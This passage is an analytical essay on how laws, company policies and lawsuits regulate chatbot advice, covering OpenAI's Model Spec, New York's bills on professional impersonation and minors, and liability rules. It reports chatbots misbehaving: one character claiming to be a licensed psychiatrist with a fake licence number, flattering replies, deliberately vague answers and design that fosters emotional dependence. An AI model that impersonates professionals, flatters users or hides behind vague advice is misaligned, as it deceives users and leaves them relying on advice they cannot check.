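A rule about chatbot advice can target who the chatbot appears to be, what it says, or how much people rely on it. Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the pain under his ribs that it is a doctor, that he has strained a muscle, and that he doesn't need to see anyone else. A ban on impersonating doctors covers only the claim to be one. A ban on unlicensed medical advice also covers the diagnosis, and a requirement that a clinician review the advice would stop him from relying on the chatbot alone. If the chatbot instead says that his body is asking for rest, it hasn't claimed to be a doctor or made a diagnosis, so it may not be covered by any of these rules.

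### What companies ask of users and models

OpenAI has one set of rules for its users and another for its models. A late 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* prohibits users from the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some users concluded that ChatGPT would stop answering such questions, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* corrected this rumour. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson for companies that use AI, describes the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability for what the chatbot produces.

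This rule restricts how people may use ChatGPT's answers but doesn't change the answers themselves. The man can still ask about his pain and get a reply tailored to him, but if it is wrong, OpenAI can argue that its terms did not allow him to use it as medical advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen, who thinks people have some responsibility to understand that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer. Her argument is less persuasive because the companies invite these questions. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a source of help with health queries, and in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which it says is meant to support medical care but not to diagnose or treat.

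OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025, it listed several ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors, including expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. If a woman writes that her brother is punishing her, for example, a chatbot that bases its advice on that unsupported premise may mislead her without inventing anything.

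OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to its post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should be open about what they do not know and help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. This guidance would apply to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues found, in which users sent messages Claude had written and later regretted sending them.

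Written values do not show how a model behaves. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec. On the day of the October update, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its Free and Go plans but, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

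Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses vagueness more directly. Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague and can openly decline to answer instead. Anthropic also wants Claude's advice to be frank and specific to the person's situation, and it accepts users relying on Claude in ways they would approve of on reflection. The reply "something is out of balance" seems to break the rule on vagueness, but it may not count as deliberate. A model may give vague answers because raters liked them during training, even if nobody intended that. Users have no practical way to enforce these rules, and either company can rewrite them.

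### Bans on posing as a professional

Governments can enforce their rules, and many of the new rules concern who the chatbot appears to be. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, whose service lets users talk to invented characters. Legal 500's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls it the first action by a state medical board alleging that a chatbot practised medicine without authorisation. According to the complaint, a character named Emilie claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London, gave a fake Pennsylvania licence number, and offered to carry out psychiatric assessments.

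Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers. But in many states, using a protected title can be enough to break the law, so a licensing board may not have to show that anyone received bad advice. This makes impersonation much easier to prove than harm. A suspicious user could also have checked Emilie's claim by looking up the licence number, but would have no similar way to check a vague remark about their state of mind.

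California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals. Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioural health care.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has acted against a similar claim in advertising. It alleged that DoNotPay, which had promoted a "robot lawyer", never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Its 2025 order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and barred it from claiming that the service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence. The order applies to claims about the service as a whole and does not require individual answers to be checkable.

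These bans remove a false reason for trust, but the experiments by Shekar and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues suggest that inaccurate or flattering answers can persuade people even without it. An honest label may therefore lower people's trust without making them much harder to persuade. The same limit probably applies to the disclosure rule in the European Union's AI Act, which requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI systems unless this is obvious.

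### New York's bill on professional advice

Legislators in New York first tried to regulate the advice itself, through bill S7263. As it stood in March, the bill would have barred companies that own, operate or deploy a chatbot from letting it give "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). According to Dechert, anyone harmed could have sued for actual damages, and also for legal costs if the violation was wilful.

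The Business Council of New York State, a business lobby, asked for a narrower bill in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026). It objected that companies would be liable even for chatbots that openly disclosed they were AI and never claimed to be a doctor or lawyer. It proposed targeting only systems that claim or imply they are licensed professionals, and said this matched the sponsors' stated intent. That is debatable, because although the bill's title refers to impersonation, the sponsors presented the bill as a way to ensure that professional advice comes only from licensed humans, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*.

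The Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026. In August its sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, introduced another bill with the same title, *S. 10675* (New York State Senate, 2026). The table shows how the proposal changed.

| Version | What a company must not do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| S7263, March 2026 | Let its chatbot give substantive advice that requires a licence | People harmed, who could sue for damages |
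| S7263A, amended May 2026 | Knowingly let its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional | The attorney general |
| S10675, August 2026 | Knowingly let its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional | The attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day |

Under the March version, the man might have had a claim if a chatbot wrongly told him that he had strained a muscle and he went to hospital too late. Under the later versions, the same statement is lawful as long as the chatbot does not pose as a doctor. None of the versions would do much for the woman who quarrelled with her brother or the technician working on a web server, because nobody needs a licence to give advice on those subjects.

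The August bill still would not let a company avoid liability by notifying users that they are talking to a chatbot, though it would require the notice. A company would not be liable if a user deliberately got round its safeguards to produce the impersonation. The bill presumes that a company knows its chatbot cannot lawfully practise medicine or law, but because it uses the word "knowingly", the attorney general might still have to prove that the company knew about the impersonation.

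Neither version is law, as far as the record shows. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that S7263 went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June, and Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists the amended bill as still pending on 20 November.

Other states have kept limits on what chatbots do, but mostly for therapy. Illinois barred AI from conducting therapy in 2025, though licensed therapists may use it for administrative work. By Legal 500's count, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont banned AI therapy chatbots in 2026. It can be hard to decide where therapy begins. If a user says she has slept badly since a quarrel and the chatbot asks about her childhood, a regulator might call the conversation therapy, while the company calls it general support.

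### Authority and flattery when the user is a minor

New York has passed a law that regulates how chatbots talk as well as what they claim. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its title refers to AI companions, but New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

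For users under 18, the law prohibits a list of "unsafe" features. Several are directly relevant to over-reliance:

- A chatbot may not imply that it has a professional relationship with the user or is an authority figure.
- It may not present replies as its personal opinions.
- It may not flatter the user.
- It may not draw on health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.
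- It may not encourage the user to avoid help from licensed professionals or appropriate adults.

The ban on discouraging outside help addresses dependence most directly, because a teenager who also talks to a doctor or a parent has someone who may catch a bad answer. The limit on memory has some experimental support, because people in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed advice slightly more often when the chatbot had their personal details. But the participants were adults, and most of the advice was harmless. Limiting memory can also make advice worse, because a chatbot that no longer has a record of a girl's diabetes may miss something important when she asks about a stomach ache.

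The ban on flattery will be harder to apply, because the law does not define flattery or sycophancy. Suppose a boy writes that he shouted at a friend and the chatbot replies that he was right to be angry. Whether this is flattery depends on what the friend did, and both the chatbot and the attorney general have only the boy's account. Cheng and colleagues could score such replies only because an online community had already judged who was in the wrong. Regulators might do better to test a chatbot with pairs of accounts of the same quarrel, one from each side. If it agrees with both sides, it is probably flattering them.

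A chatbot can follow all of these rules and still give useless replies. The law does not require replies to be accurate, to state what is unknown, or to be checkable. The ban on personal opinions might encourage empty replies, since "some people find that an apology helps" is not worded as an opinion and would be true in almost any situation. A careful company could instead have its chatbot tell the girl what an apology might achieve and what she does not yet know about her friend.

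The law lets companies offer the prohibited features only after they use an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. A user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. The law exempts chatbots that can discuss only customer service or technical assistance, as well as systems a business uses internally. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and any contract term that waives a company's liability is void.

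Common Sense Media, a child safety organisation, supported the bill. The Business Council argued that it would effectively cut minors off from important online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That overstates what the text does, because the law prohibits features and does not ban chatbots. The prediction could still prove partly right if companies find it cheaper to block minors than to build a version without these features. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* also criticised private lawsuits and punitive damages, but this criticism no longer applies because the final bill leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

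### Keeping a professional in charge

Some rules limit reliance by requiring a professional to make the final decision. California's AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), it requires clinics and hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care, and bars them from letting AI perform on its own any clinical function that requires a licence. This should help patients whose doctors consult AI, but it does little for people who ask a chatbot at home. The law treats companies that market health chatbots to consumers as health care providers only for the purpose of medical confidentiality, so it protects users' information without regulating the chatbot's advice.

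Utah is trying a different approach, in which AI systems are given more independence as they meet performance targets. Under an agreement announced in October 2026, the company Nolla Health may use AI to prescribe skin treatments for acne based on photographs of the patient's face. Doctors review every prescription at first, but by the final phase they only have to review a sample of at least 10%. To move to the next phase, the system must agree with the doctors in 95% of cases and miss none of the warning signs that should stop a prescription.

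This scheme works because a prescription is specific enough for a doctor to compare with what she would have prescribed. She could neither agree nor disagree with advice to "restore balance to the skin". But the standard still allows a fair number of errors, since the system could differ from the doctors on 50 of 1,000 prescriptions and still pass, provided it missed no warning signs. Doctors who see the AI's choice before forming their own may also agree with it too easily, as people did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. That would raise the agreement rate without improving the prescriptions.

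Federal law in the United States comes close to requiring that some advice be checkable. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. A program that gave a doctor only a vague remark would leave her nothing to review. But this is only a condition for an exemption, and the exemption does not cover software that advises patients, who are less able than doctors to judge an answer.

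The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a product sold to the public is a medical device largely by looking at what its maker intends. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle is generally not a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A company therefore has a legal reason to describe its chatbot as a source of information or support. That description may not match how people use the chatbot, since many people use chatbots to diagnose symptoms.

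The EU's AI Act explicitly refers to over-reliance. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to make human oversight possible and help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This duty concerns people who supervise a system, for instance at a hospital or an employer, so it is unlikely to help someone who asks a general chatbot about a quarrel. Awareness may also not be enough, because people can know that a system makes mistakes and still fail to recognise one.

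### Who pays when advice causes harm

When these rules fail to prevent harm, the injured person or the family may sue. In January 2026, families settled five lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. According to Legal 500, the families alleged that the chatbots had no procedure for bringing in clinical help, did not verify users' ages, and did not alert parents when a minor expressed thoughts of self-harm. They also alleged that design features fostered emotional dependence. These claims concern how far the product encouraged people to rely on it, and they could succeed without proof that anything the chatbot said was false.

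Because the families settled, no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths or whether the companies were legally responsible. After seeing competitors pay, other companies may still add age checks and crisis procedures. The settlements offer less guidance on ordinary bad advice, such as a wrong guess about gallstones, where there may be no pattern of dependence.

A new EU product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but generally has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. It is unclear whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who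 followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on.

A company might argue that its chatbot's answers are information in the same sense. The injured user could reply that a newspaper only carries what a columnist wrote, whereas a chatbot's software produces the answer itself, so a dangerous answer shows that the software works badly. The user's argument seems stronger, but the courts have not yet decided the question. Either way, a specific answer is easier to sue over. The horseradish column specified a plant and a number of hours, so the error was easy to see. If the advice had been to "let nature warm the joint", the reader would have had trouble proving that following it caused her injury.

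### Strict limits and lost access

People who want strict limits argue that an adviser should be accountable. A doctor who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, and her insurer may have to compensate the patient. A chatbot has no licence, and its maker's terms may make the user responsible. Licensing also protects people before anything goes wrong, which matters when patients cannot judge advice for themselves. *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (New York State Senate, 2026), from the committee that Gonzalez chairs, presents the bills as an urgent response to concerns about chatbots, especially their use by minors and in mental health settings.

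If chatbots stopped answering medical questions, some people would lose help they cannot easily replace. Many of those who ask a chatbot because they cannot pay for a doctor's visit would probably not see a doctor instead. How much they would lose depends on how good the advice is. The Oxford trial suggests that the loss would have been small with the models of 2024, at least for people who have access to a good public health website.

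This argument is weaker against bans on impersonation. A poor patient can learn about depression from a chatbot that doesn't pretend to be a psychiatrist, and the pretence may keep her from looking for a real one. The argument is strongest against a rule like the March version of S7263. Under that version, a company could have been liable for correct and useful advice that only a licensed person may give, if someone could show that the advice had caused harm. A legislature could reduce this problem by making companies liable only for advice that falls below a stated standard of care, as it does with doctors, but courts would then have to work out what standard a chatbot should meet.

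### Whether liability makes answers vaguer

Companies could also respond to liability by making their chatbots vaguer. The risk of a lawsuit works like the penalty for errors in the scoring rule discussed earlier. If nobody can sue over a vague answer, then the more an error costs a company, the surer it has to be before a specific answer is worth the risk. Some of this caution is desirable, because a chatbot that is 40% sure of a diagnosis should not state it as fact, but replacing the diagnosis with a vague answer is also a problem.

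Saying "I don't know" carries as little legal risk as a vague reply, so liability alone gives a company no reason to prefer vagueness. The company does have a reason if users rate a soothing, empty answer above an admission of ignorance. The March version of S7263 might also have encouraged vagueness, because it applied only to "substantive" advice and a company could have argued that an empty reply was not substantive. A ban on impersonation creates much less pressure to be vague, since a chatbot can comply by dropping the false title and keeping its answers specific.

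There is good evidence that professionals change their behaviour to avoid lawsuits. In 1996 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported that when American states limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. The doctors had apparently been ordering care that protected them more than their patients. Liability can therefore distort what an adviser does, but in this case it led to extra treatment, and the study did not measure whether doctors spoke more vaguely.

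In 2025 OpenAI changed its terms of use, and ChatGPT went on answering medical and legal questions as before. This suggests an easier response to liability than making answers vague, since a company that can shift responsibility to its users through its terms has little need to change the answers. New York's proposals would make that shift harder, because a notice would no longer protect the company. Companies that cannot disclaim an answer have more reason to improve it, withhold it or make it vague.

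An auditor could measure which of these they choose by putting the same questions to a chatbot before and after a liability law takes effect, both in that state and in one without such a law. Graders would then count how many replies name a cause, how many say "I don't know" and how many rule nothing out. More "I don't know" replies would suggest that the law had made the chatbot's answers more careful. If replies that rule nothing out increased instead, the law would have reduced provably wrong answers without giving users better advice. New York's law for minors will allow a related test from January 2027, because an auditor can compare the same chatbot's replies to a 15-year-old and an adult about the same quarrel.
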